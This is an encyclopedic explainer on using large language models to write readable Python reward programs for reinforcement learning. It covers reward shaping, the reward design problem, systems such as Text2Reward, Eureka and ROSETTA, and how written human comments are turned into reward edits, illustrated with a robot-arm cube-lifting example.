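# Language models that write readable reward functions from expert feedback, and the policies those rewards train

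## Reward functions and the problem of designing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A reward function is the rule that assigns this reward, as a number, to each state and action. People have traditionally written reward functions by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models write them as short programs, usually in Python, and revise them after a person comments on the trained agent's behaviour, compares several behaviours or demonstrates the task. A reward function in this form is called a reward program, and a person can read and edit it much more easily than a neural network.

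### How an agent learns from reward

Take a robot arm that must lift a cube off a table and hold it at a marker for two seconds. The state is everything the controller can observe: the arm's joint angles, the position of the gripper, the position of the cube. An action is a command to the motors. At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$; the environment then supplies a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define the agent's goal as a policy that maximises the expected return, the discounted sum of all future rewards:

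$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} R_{i+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

Training mostly happens in a simulator, because the policy starts out close to random and would break a real arm. The simulator runs the policy and records what happens in a rollout. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to high returns more probable, and the cycle repeats, often for a million steps or more. The designer's request, "lift the cube and hold it", affects training only through the numbers that the reward function produces.

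### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the cube is 1 when the arm has held the cube at the marker for two seconds and 0 at all other times. This sparse reward is hard to get wrong but also hard to learn from. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that success in robot manipulation registers only after a full sequence of reaching, grasping and placing, and that the delay obscures which of those actions led to it. If a random policy completes the hold once in 100,000 rollouts, the other 99,999 all score zero, and the reward gives the algorithm no basis for ranking them.

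Sparse rewards work when the learner already succeeds occasionally. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of language models that learn to program, where the reward is 1 if the model's code passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. A robot arm with a random policy does not have these occasional successes to learn from.

A dense reward gives the agent something at nearly every step. For the cube it might look like this:

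```python
def reward(gripper, cube, marker, grasped):
    reach = -distance(gripper, cube)
    lift = 2.0 * cube.height
    hold = 5.0 * (grasped and distance(cube, marker) < 0.02)
    return reach + lift + hold
```

Each of the three components is a reward term with its own weight. The reward rises slightly as soon as the gripper moves toward the cube, so the algorithm gets feedback to guide its learning long before the first successful lift.

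Every term and weight in a reward function can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 per step while the gripper is near the cube, plus a bonus of 50 for a completed hold, which ends the rollout. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm that hovers forever collects $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. An arm that hovers for $T$ steps and then completes the hold collects $100 - 50 \times 0.99^T$, which is less than 100 for every $T$. The best policy under this reward therefore never lifts the cube, and a better learning algorithm would only find that policy sooner.

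The classic real case is a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

Adding guidance of this kind to a task's own reward is known as reward shaping. The designer trains the agent on $R + F$, where $F$ is the guidance, and still judges it on $R$ alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping bugs to guidance that lacks one particular form:

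$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$, the potential, is any fixed function that scores states, for example minus the distance from gripper to cube, and $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The agent gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses reward when it moves back. Over a whole rollout the terms cancel in pairs, and the discounted total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so shaping of this form cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

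This guarantee is strong, but its use here is limited. It concerns which policy is optimal and implies little about how fast an agent learns it. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, although they tolerated badly chosen weights much better than ordinary shaping terms did. The guarantee also covers only additions to a task reward that stays in place. A reward program from a language model usually replaces the task reward, and Bahrpeyma points out that preserving the original optimum is then undefined unless someone explicitly links the two rewards. So for most of the programs that language models write, the designer has to train an agent to see what policy the reward produces.

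### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this search for a good reward into a formal problem. In the notation that later papers use, it reads:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, for instance all the Python functions a language model might write for the cube, and $R$ is one of them. $M$ is the environment, here the simulated table, arm and cube. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learner, which takes a reward function, trains in $M$, and produces a policy. $F$ is the fitness, the designer's measure of how good that policy is (a different $F$ from the shaping term above). $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, since two training runs with the same reward can end in different policies. $R^*$ is a reward function whose trained policies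 have the highest average fitness. For the cube, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses the rate of successful two-second holds as fitness, so eight successes in ten attempts give $F = 0.8$.

Singh and colleagues showed by experiment why using $F$ itself as the agent's reward can be a bad idea. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

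Many of these beat every reward based on fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 even though the designer did not care about thirst in itself. All the rewards that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some rewards made not being thirsty so valuable that the agent ate too seldom. The simplest fitness-based reward, positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The researchers guessed that the learner needed negative rewards to push it into trying new actions.

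So the best reward depends on the learner as well as the goal. A learner with unlimited experience could work out that water leads to food, but one with a finite life does better if the reward already encodes that fact. Similarly, without the reach term in the cube program, the arm would have to discover by accident that it must touch the cube first.

A second reason to keep reward and fitness separate is that the designer may have no formula for fitness. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because anyone who could write down a good measure of, say, good driving could arguably write a good reward just as easily. They therefore use human judgment as the fitness function. A person watches rollouts from two policies and picks the better one, without having to quantify what made it better.

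Before language models, people did this search themselves, mostly by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight teams that described their process had worked this way. The resulting reward function inevitably reflects the situations its designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment it was written for, rather than as the full statement of the goal.

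### Reward programs and learned reward models

The main alternative to writing a reward is to fit one to human choices. A person sees two rollouts, $\tau^1$ and $\tau^2$, and says which is better. A neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ gives each step of a rollout a reward $r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$, and the sum over the rollout is its score $\hat r_\theta(\tau)$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, converts the two scores into a probability that the person prefers the first:

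$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{\exp \hat r_\theta(\tau^1)}{\exp \hat r_\theta(\tau^1) + \exp \hat r_\theta(\tau^2)}$$

If one cube-lifting rollout scores 3 and another scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or about 88%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The fitted network then serves as the reward function for ordinary reinforcement learning. Fitting the network is the first half of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers made famous.

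Such a model needs no list of named variables and can pick up preferences that nobody could put into words. But the formula rewards any feature that separates the chosen rollouts from the rejected ones. If the arm happened to approach from the left in most of the chosen rollouts, the network may learn to reward that direction. Hwang et al. (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, try to reduce this problem by having people add a reason to each choice. Their reward models predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as earlier methods when conditions changed.

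A mistake like the one about the left side would be a line of code in a reward program, but in a learned model it is spread over thousands or millions of weights. Hazra and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer programs for safety-critical uses such as driving. A small example comes from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which used a language model to write a dense reward for a simulated walking task. The program set a target speed of 1 metre per second and penalised anything faster, although the task does not treat fast walking as a mistake. Anyone who knows the task can spot this from a single constant near the top of the code.

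A reward function can be readable and still wrong, sometimes because the simulator doesn't expose the variables needed to write a correct one. If the cube environment has no variable for how hard the gripper squeezes, for example, no term can directly reward a gentle grip. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a generated reward may be implemented precisely but misaligned with the behaviour its designer intended when the available variables miss something important.

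### Semantic match, optimizability and satisfaction

In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues built a system that turns spoken-style comments into reward code, and they measured three aspects of a good reward program separately. Semantic match is how well the code expresses what the person asked for, which an expert can judge by reading it before any training. Optimizability is how reliably a learning algorithm trained on the program reaches the program's own goal. Satisfaction is the person's judgment of whether the trained policy does what they wanted.

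Good results on one of the three do not guarantee good results on another. The invented cases below cover each way results on the three can differ when a person asks the arm to lift the cube and hold it at the marker for two seconds.

| Semantic match | Optimizable | Satisfied | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The code pays 1 for a full two-second hold and 0 otherwise. The arm never completes a hold by chance, so it learns nothing. |
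| Yes | Yes | No | The arm learns to hold the cube at the marker but jerks violently on the way up. The request did not mention smoothness. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The code requires the cube to be within 1 mm of the marker. The arm always stops 5 mm short, and the person cannot see the difference. |
| No | Yes | No | The code pays once, when the cube first reaches the marker's height. The arm learns to throw it. |
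| No | Yes | Yes | The code rewards holding the cube at a fixed spot and ignores the marker. In this scene the marker happens to stand at that spot. |
| No | No | Yes | The code asks for a spot beyond the arm's reach. At full stretch, the arm happens to hold the cube at the marker. |

In the two cases where the person is satisfied despite a poor match, the result depends on how the scene happens to be arranged, and moving the marker would reveal the mismatch. The throwing arm is more worrying in practice because its training curve looks excellent. The success rate on a program's own goal measures only how well that goal can be optimized. A benchmark score measures how well the policy meets a task definition that the benchmark's makers fixed in advance, which may not be what a particular person wants.

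Both kinds of training failure are common enough to matter. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counts them among the rewards that Eureka, an influential system in which a language model writes and revises reward code, produced for 20 robot-hand tasks. Of these rewards, 21.2% gave no useful learning signal, and both reward and success rate stayed near zero throughout training. Another 10.4% led agents to high reward while they failed the task. The exact rates deserve some caution because the researchers were promoting a rival method, but they suggest that the first kind of failure is about twice as common as the second.

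"Transfer to policy learning" means that when a reward function's code expresses what a person asked for, an agent can also learn from it and the person is satisfied with the result.

### The simulated tasks

Most of the evidence on that passage comes from five families of simulated tasks.

- MuJoCo is a physics engine. Tasks built on it include making a humanoid run upright and making a robot hand open a door.
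- Meta-World is a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or inserting a peg.
- ManiSkill is another set of manipulation tasks, in which an arm picks up, pushes or stacks objects.
- Isaac Gym is a simulator from the chipmaker Nvidia that runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor, which makes it cheap to train many policies.
- HumanoidBench has a simulated humanoid perform whole-body tasks such as walking and crawling.

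These environments often come with a reference reward, a reward function that people wrote for the task. Experimenters usually withhold it from the language model, which has to design a reward from a description of the task and information about the environment's variables.

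## Prompting a language model for a first reward program

To get a first reward program, a researcher sends a language model one long message, the prompt, and the model returns code. The model has no rollouts to learn from yet, and usually no reference reward to copy, so the prompt has to include any information the model needs about this particular environment.

### What the prompt contains

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for robot arms and simulated walkers, and its prompt for arm tasks is fairly typical. The prompt starts with the type of robot and the range of its actions, followed by advice on what a manipulation reward usually includes: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal state, a penalty on large actions, and sometimes extra constraints on the object or the robot. It then gives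 the environment's variables, some functions for working with rotations, and a one-sentence description of the task. It ends with the required format, a Python function with a fixed name that returns a single number.

The list of variables probably matters most, because a reward program can only use quantities that the simulator exposes. Xie and colleagues write the list as an outline of Python classes, with a type and a short comment for each variable. An outline in this style for the cube task could look like this:

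```python
class Environment:
    robot: Arm
    cube: Block
    marker: Array[3]        # target for the cube's centre, in metres

class Arm:
    gripper: Array[3]       # point midway between the fingertips
    joint_speeds: Array[7]
    def is_holding(block) -> bool

class Block:
    position: Array[3]      # centre of the block; z = height above table
    velocity: Array[3]
```

The comments supply facts that the model would otherwise have to guess. Without a comment on `position`, for example, the model could not tell whether it meant the centre of the block or its base. In a 4 cm cube, these points are 2 cm apart, enough to ruin a reward that requires the cube to be within 2 cm of the marker.

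A prompt like this contains considerable expertise. Someone who knows the environment has to write the outline, and the advice includes a tip that writing rewards in stages can make training more stable. So when Xie and colleagues describe the method as open to people with no background in programming or reinforcement learning, this applies to the person making the request, not the person preparing the prompt.

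The prompt may also include a worked example. Text2Reward keeps a library of instructions paired with working reward programs, finds the instruction most similar to the new one, and adds that pair to the prompt. Researchers call prompting with examples few-shot and prompting without them zero-shot.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to avoid putting any code in the prompt. The user describes the system in ordinary language. One call to the model extracts a list of the state and action variables, and another writes the reward. This could help when no source code exists, as with a physical robot. In their tests, though, Cardenoso and Caarls compiled the descriptions from public documentation and the simulator's source, so someone still had to read the code.

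### A reward program for the cube

Most reward programs that language models write are weighted sums of named terms:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, f_k(s,a)$$

Each $f_k$ measures one thing, such as how close the gripper is to the cube, and $w_k$ is its weight. The program below is a fuller version of the earlier reward for lifting the cube and holding it at the marker for two seconds. Its three terms contribute at most 1, 2 and 5, respectively, at each time step.

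```python
import numpy as np

def compute_reward(gripper, cube, marker, grasped):
    to_cube = np.linalg.norm(gripper - cube)
    to_marker = np.linalg.norm(cube - marker)
    raised = (cube[2] - 0.02) / (marker[2] - 0.02)

    reach = 1 - np.tanh(5 * to_cube)
    lift = 2 * np.clip(raised, 0, 1) if grasped else 0
    hold = 5 if grasped and to_marker < 0.02 else 0

    terms = {"reach": reach, "lift": lift, "hold": hold}
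    return reach + lift + hold, terms
```

- `import numpy as np` loads NumPy, the usual Python library for arithmetic on vectors.
- `def compute_reward(...)` names the function and its inputs. The simulator calls it at every time step with the positions of the gripper, the cube and the marker, each as three coordinates in metres, and a true-or-false value for whether the gripper is holding the cube.
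- `to_cube` is the straight-line distance from the gripper to the cube, and `to_marker` is the distance from the cube to the marker.
- `raised` is how far up the cube is, as a fraction of the way to the marker's height. `cube[2]` is the height of the cube's centre, which is 0.02 m when the cube rests on the table. Subtracting 0.02 from both heights makes the fraction 0 on the table and 1 at the marker's height.
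- `reach` is 1 when the gripper is at the cube and falls toward 0 with distance. The function `tanh` rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows, so the term is about 0.24 at 20 cm and 0.76 at 5 cm.
- `lift` grows from 0 to 2 as the cube rises. `np.clip` keeps the fraction between 0 and 1, so raising the cube above the marker earns nothing extra. The term is 0 unless the gripper has hold of the cube, so knocking it into the air earns nothing either.
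- `hold` adds 5 on every step in which the gripper has the cube and the cube's centre is less than 2 cm from the marker.
- `terms` stores the three values under their names, so that the designer can plot each one separately during training.
- `return` sends back the total, which is what the agent learns from, along with the named values.

The code omits the two-second duration given in the request. The function receives one time step at a time and has no memory, so it rewards every moment at the marker, and several short holds earn as much as one long hold with the same total length. It would need a timer as an input to reward an unbroken hold.

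GPT-4's zero-shot program for a similar task, lifting a cube by 0.2 m, also adds up terms for approaching, grasping and lifting, but its weights make less sense. A grasp adds 0.2 per step. The lift term is minus 0.4 times the distance between the cube's height and the goal, so raising the cube's centre from 0.02 m to 0.2 m adds only $0.4 \times 0.18 = 0.072$. An arm that grips the cube but leaves it on the table therefore already gains most of the reward those two terms can add. The code comments label the terms as stages, but the program adds them all at every step, whatever the arm has achieved. Xie and colleagues found that plain sums like this one were less effective than few-shot programs, which switched on the lift term only after a grasp.

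### When the code does not run

Language models sometimes write reward programs that call a function that does not exist or subtract vectors of different lengths, so the system runs each program before training starts. If the program crashes, the system sends the code and the error message back to the language model, which writes a corrected version, and this repeats until the program runs. In Text2Reward, this cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. Cardenoso and Caarls also test whether the output has the right type and shape, since a function that returns three numbers instead of one may run without an error and only break the training code later.

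In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) dealt with programs that crash by asking the language model for 16 at once. If each had an independent 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in about one batch in 65,000. In every environment they tried, at least one program in the first batch ran.

These checks catch only code that crashes or returns the wrong kind of output. If the cube program used `np.tanh(5 * to_cube)` instead of `1 - np.tanh(5 * to_cube)`, it would run without errors but reward the arm for moving away from the cube.

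### Three early designs

Three systems from 2023 gave the language model very different amounts of freedom.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave it the least. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wrote all the reward terms in advance, and GPT-4 filled in the settings. Each term penalises the gap between some quantity and its target:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

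Here $\psi_i$ is a target, $r_i$ is the error relative to that target, and $n_i$ is a function, such as squaring, that makes errors in either direction positive. If a robot dog's torso is at 0.3 m and the target is 0.65 m, the error is −0.35, and with squaring and a weight of 1 the term contributes about −0.12.

In the first of two calls, GPT-4 used the user's request to fill in a form about the motion, with blanks for torso height, tilt, foot positions and so on. For a request to stand on the hind legs, the completed form would have the torso tilted up 90 degrees at about 0.65 m, the height the prompt gives for an upright robot. In the second call, GPT-4 turned the form into code that set the targets. The researchers had already chosen a default weight for each reward term, and GPT-4 could switch a term off by setting its weight to zero.

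The system used a planner, MuJoCo MPC, instead of training a policy. The planner used the simulator to search for a sequence of actions that would score well over the next few moments, carried out the start of that sequence, and then planned again. This let the user watch the behaviour immediately and ask for changes.

Yu and colleagues tested nine tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and eight on an arm with a humanlike hand. They generated ten responses per task and ran each one 50 times. The system solved 90% of the tasks, and their main baseline, Code-as-Policies, solved 50%. In the baseline, GPT-4 wrote a plan using ready-made movements instead of writing a reward. The gap depends a lot on which movements the baseline was given, and it had only three for the four-legged robot. The form was also important. Without it, GPT-4 often wrote a drawer-opening reward that had a term for the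 drawer but none for bringing the hand to the handle.

A planner that can look ahead in the simulator needs less guidance than an agent that learns by trial and error, so these results are weak evidence that such rewards can train a policy. When Xie and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning, it worked on only two of their seven ManiSkill2 tasks, partly because the preset terms treat every object as a single point, which is too simple for an object like an office chair. The method's designers noted that the preset terms made the system more stable but less flexible. For example, it could not change the reward partway through a task.

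Text2Reward dropped the preset terms and had GPT-4 write the whole function from the class outline. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a policy on it. Xie and colleagues compared the results with the reference rewards on 17 robot arm tasks, ten from Meta-World and seven from ManiSkill2, with five training runs per reward. On 13 of the 17, the generated rewards matched or beat the reference in final success rate and speed of learning. On four, they were better on at least one measure. The researchers had tuned the learning algorithm on the reference rewards and kept those settings for the generated ones, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the reference.

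The researchers also asked for six movements that had no expert-written reward, such as a back flip by a one-legged hopper. They watched 100 rollouts of each and judged success themselves, reporting rates between 94% and 100%. These rates reflect the researchers' own satisfaction more than performance on an independent measure.

Each few-shot prompt contained one example from another task, and in the two cube tasks GPT-4 probably copied its reward weights from that example. Its program for moving a cube to a goal had the same structure as the reference reward but different weights, which Xie and colleagues took as a sign that language models can tune a reward's numbers. But those weights, 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, are exactly the ones in the reference reward for lifting a cube. The few-shot program for lifting likewise has the values 5 and 1 from the reference reward for moving.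 Copying the weights is sensible, but it would mean that human experts had already tuned them.

A generated reward can also outperform the reference by leaving out part of the task. In the door-opening task, the policy trained with the few-shot program learned faster than the one trained with the reference, partly because the program omitted the final stage, in which the arm steadies the door. The resulting policy finished the task in a slightly different way. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user wants the door steadied.

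The third design, Eureka, replaced the outline with the environment's source code. A script extracts the parts that define the state and action variables and leaves out any reward code. The rest of the prompt contains only general tips and a request to return each reward term by name, as the cube program does. Using the source code saves an expert from writing an outline for every environment, provided the code is available and its variable names make sense.

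Eureka's first batch of 16 free-form reward programs, written before any revision, can be compared with rewards built from preset terms. Ma and colleagues also gave their version of Language to Rewards 16 attempts per run, and built its preset terms from pieces of the reference rewards where they could. It did about as well as Eureka's first batch on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but worse overall, with the largest gaps on robot-hand tasks. With a capable model, being free to write new terms seems to have helped more than having expert-made ones.

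### Other ways for a language model to supply reward

A language model can provide a reward without writing code. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compares code with three alternatives.

In direct scoring, the model scores the current situation, for example from 0 to 5 for progress toward the goal. This is simple but takes a lot of computation, because a training run of a million steps needs up to a million model calls. With a reward program, the model is needed only once, to write the program, and the simulator can then run it with almost no extra computation.

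With AI feedback, a language model compares two situations and picks the one that shows more progress. A neural network then learns a reward from many such choices, just as it would from human choices. The language model is no longer needed once policy training starts.

The embedding method skips the model's written answers. An encoder turns the observation $o$ and a description of the goal $g$ into vectors $e(o)$ and $e(g)$, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

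$$r(o) = \frac{e(o)\cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(o)\rVert\,\lVert e(g)\rVert}$$

The embedding of an image of a gripper around a raised cube should point in roughly the same direction as the embedding of the sentence "the gripper is holding the cube in the air", though this is not guaranteed.

Klissarov and colleagues trained agents with each kind of reward on web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and three Meta-World tasks. AI feedback was the only method that worked in all four settings. Direct scoring nearly matched it on the short web tasks but fell well behind on NetHack, and embeddings did worst overall. The results for code depended on whether the environment had named variables the program could use.

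The Meta-World results show how much the prompt matters. When GPT-4o had access to the robot's variables but no background knowledge about the environment's functions, its rewards led to 5% success. Adding that knowledge to the prompt raised success to 76%. For the open model Llama 3 70B, it raised success only from 0% to 10%. AI feedback, using a much smaller model and only camera images, reached 72%, although it reached only 15% on one of the three tasks, sweeping an object into a hole.

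Given the margins of error, 76% and 72% are effectively a tie. These models are now old, and newer ones may need less help. The comparison still suggests using AI feedback when the agent has only a picture, and code when the simulator has well-documented variables. Code is also the only one of the four that produces a short rule a person can inspect.

### A walking reward that favours standing still

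A complete prompt and a stronger model do not guarantee a good reward. For the walking task whose speed limit came up earlier, *Residual Reward Models* gave GPT-5 the environment's source without the reference reward and asked it to design one. The researchers sampled five programs, kept the one that executed best, and made no revisions. With $v$ for forward speed, $u$ for how upright the torso is (1 when upright, −1 when upside down) and $h$ for torso height, the program computes:

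$$R = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v-1}{0.25}\right)^2} + 0.5\cdot\frac{u+1}{2} + 0.5\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{h-1.2}{0.2}\right)^2}$$

GPT-5 picked the right three quantities. The values 1 and 1.2 come from the source, which names them as the walking speed and the standing height. They are minimums in the reference reward, but GPT-5 made them exact targets. That explains the speed limit, and its reward also penalizes standing taller than 1.2 metres.

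The way GPT-5's program combines the terms causes more trouble. It adds posture and speed, whereas the reference reward multiplies a posture score by $(5m+1)/6$, where $m$ is the speed, limited to between 0 and 1. For a walker with perfect posture, the two rewards compare as follows.

| Speed (m/s) | Generated reward, % of maximum | Reference reward, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 25 |
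| 0.5 | 57 | 58 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 57 | 100 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 100 |

Standing still earns half of the maximum generated reward. Speeding up from 0 to 0.1 metres per second raises the generated reward by about 0.1% and the reference reward by 50%. An untrained walker barely moves, so early in training nearly all the useful guidance comes from the two posture terms, which are already at their maximum when the walker stands still. In the terms of the previous section, the semantic match is partial, and the program is also hard to optimize.

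The researchers used this program as a starting point and added a neural network that learned corrections from preferences, but did not train an agent on the program alone. On the walking tasks, the combination of program and network learned more slowly than one that started from a single handwritten term for staying upright. On the Meta-World arm tasks, however, the language model's rewards were the best of the three kinds of starting point they tried. The researchers suggest that language models have more difficulty with the dynamics of walking than with arm tasks.

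In two arm tasks, agents that saw only camera images trained on language-written rewards alone, and their success rate stayed near 0%. The reward programs had no access to the object's current position, so they could reward the hand only for approaching the goal or the object's starting position. This is another case of missing variables, which better code could not have fixed.

One good program is also weak evidence that the next request will produce another. Cardenoso and Caarls ran their own system and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using a small, cheap model. Even after several rounds of automatic revision, the rewards from both systems did worse on average than the reference on every task. The best of the ten runs was often competitive, and their own system's best run beat the reference on three of the five tasks. A stronger model might do better on average, but finding the best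 run requires training agents on many candidate rewards and having a way to judge the resulting policies.

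## Turning written comments into reward code

People often realize what they want from a robot only after watching it do something they don't want. Once a policy has been trained on a first reward program, the user can watch it and respond, most simply with a written comment such as "slower" or "not that one". A language model then has to turn that short comment into a change to the reward code.

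### From a remark to an edit

Suppose an arm trained with the cube program from the previous section snatches the cube off the table and holds it at the marker. The user watches a video of this and writes, "Good, but be gentler with it."

The language model has to decide what "it" refers to, which here is probably the cube. It also has to decide whether the goal has changed. "Good" suggests that the user still wants the cube at the marker, so the reach, lift and hold terms should stay, and only the manner of the lift should change. Next, the model needs a variable that corresponds to "gentler". The user could mean a slower lift or a weaker grip, but the environment exposes the cube's velocity and not the force of the grip. That leaves the edit itself, with a threshold and a weight that the user never mentioned:

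```python
speed = np.linalg.norm(cube_velocity)
gentle = -0.5 if speed > 0.3 else 0
```

The program takes `cube_velocity` as a new input and adds `gentle` to its sum of reward terms, so the agent loses 0.5 on every step when the cube moves faster than 0.3 metres per second.

This edit matches the comment but would probably have no effect. Suppose the marker is 30 cm above the cube's starting position and the simulator runs 20 steps per second. At 1 metre per second the lift takes 6 steps, and the arm spends the next 14 at the marker. At 0.3 metres per second the lift takes all 20. Each step at the marker earns 8 and each step on the way up earns about 2, so over 20 steps the fast arm earns about 124 before penalties and the slow arm about 40. The penalty subtracts only $6 \times 0.5 = 3$ from the fast arm's total. The slow lift would earn more only if the penalty exceeded 14 per step, and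 a penalty that large might teach an untrained arm to leave the cube alone.

A comment such as "now put it on the shelf" changes the task, so the lift and hold terms and the test that counts successes all need a new target. If the language model treats the comment as a remark about how the arm should move, the arm will keep going to the marker. Hazra and colleagues avoid some of these problems in REvolve by letting people select prepared comments with checkboxes, but this limits what people can ask for.

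### Early experiments with a fixed goal

Text2Reward and Eureka used a single GPT-4 call to interpret each written comment. The prompt contained the old reward program and the person's comment, and GPT-4 returned a new program.

In Text2Reward, the user watched a video of the trained policy and described what had gone wrong. On a ManiSkill2 task in which a robot arm stacks one cube on another, success rose from 0 to almost 100% within three rounds of comments when the first reward program came from a few-shot prompt. Comments helped much less when it came from a zero-shot prompt, so they seem to have repaired a nearly adequate reward more easily than a poor one. Xie and colleagues also used a comment to clarify an ambiguous request for a simulated four-legged "ant" to lie down, specifying which way up its body should be.

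Ma and colleagues used written comments in Eureka to teach a simulated humanoid to run. Early policies moved forward by squat-jumping, and a later one waddled with its torso too low. A person described each fault in a sentence, and the language model revised the reward. The researchers then showed videos of the resulting policy and the best policy from Eureka's automatic search to 20 people unfamiliar with the project. Fifteen preferred the policy shaped by comments, although it ran about a quarter slower. Speed was the benchmark score for this task, so a search guided by that score alone would have rejected the gait most people preferred.

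Both experiments are demonstrations on very few tasks. The 20 people in the Eureka study judged the gaits but did not write the comments, and neither experiment was designed to test how well people outside a research team can steer a reward. The person's goal, a stack of cubes or an upright run, also stayed fixed throughout, and each comment brought the policy closer to it.

### ROSETTA

Srivastava and colleagues designed ROSETTA for people who change their minds. In their formulation, a person watches a rollout of the previous policy $\pi^{(t-1)}$ at round $t$ and writes a comment $h^{(t)}$. The system knows the original task description and all the comments so far, and has to produce a reward program $R^{(t)}$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

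$$F^{(t)}\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R^{(t)})\big)$$

As before, $\mathcal{A}_M$ trains a policy on the reward in environment $M$. The fitness $F^{(t)}$ is the person's satisfaction at round $t$. It has no formula and can change from one comment to the next, so the system cannot spend many rounds improving its answer to a single comment. ROSETTA therefore divides the work among several language model calls. GPT-4o interprets the comment and plans the reward, and o1-mini writes the code.

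The first module, grounding, rewrites the comment so that it makes sense on its own. In one case a robot arm was supposed to push a ball to the centre of a target, and the person wrote "no, get it to the center". "It" means the ball, "the center" means the centre of the target, and "get" means push. "No" is harder to interpret. The reward was already based on reaching the centre, so the person was rejecting the robot's performance, not its goal. In the previous round they had also asked for the robot to start further back, and presumably still wanted that. The grounded comment says that the robot failed to push the ball to the centre as requested, and should push it there while still starting further back.

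To interpret a comment like this, the module needs a description of what happened in the video. For short tasks, it takes every fifth frame, and GPT-4o describes each one using the objects' recorded coordinates, because the model was poor at judging positions and motion from images alone. GPT-4o then describes the movement between frames, and the combined text forms the description of the rollout.

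The grounding prompt includes a rule that people never refer to something absent from the video, so GPT-4o must treat any unfamiliar word as a name for something in it. This works well for loose vocabulary. When an annotator asked for a green cube to go next to "the pink cube", the module correctly chose the purple one. However, the rule also pushes the model to guess when it should ask the person what they meant.

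A separate call checks whether the goal has changed. If the comment replaces the task, GPT-4o rewrites the one-sentence task description. If the comment adds to the task, GPT-4o extends the description. For example, when someone asked the robot to pick up "the other items", the goal changed from putting an apple in a drawer to putting both an apple and a soup can in it. If the comment concerns only how the robot did the task, the description stays the same.

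The staging module plans the reward in words before anyone writes code. Each stage must be a single outcome, such as the gripper reaching a point or an object reaching a place. For the request "nestle the ball into the bin", the plan translated "nestle" into a stage that rewards placing the ball in a corner of the bin, within a tight tolerance. Staging also gives the agent intermediate rewards, which it needs because a comment usually describes only the end result.

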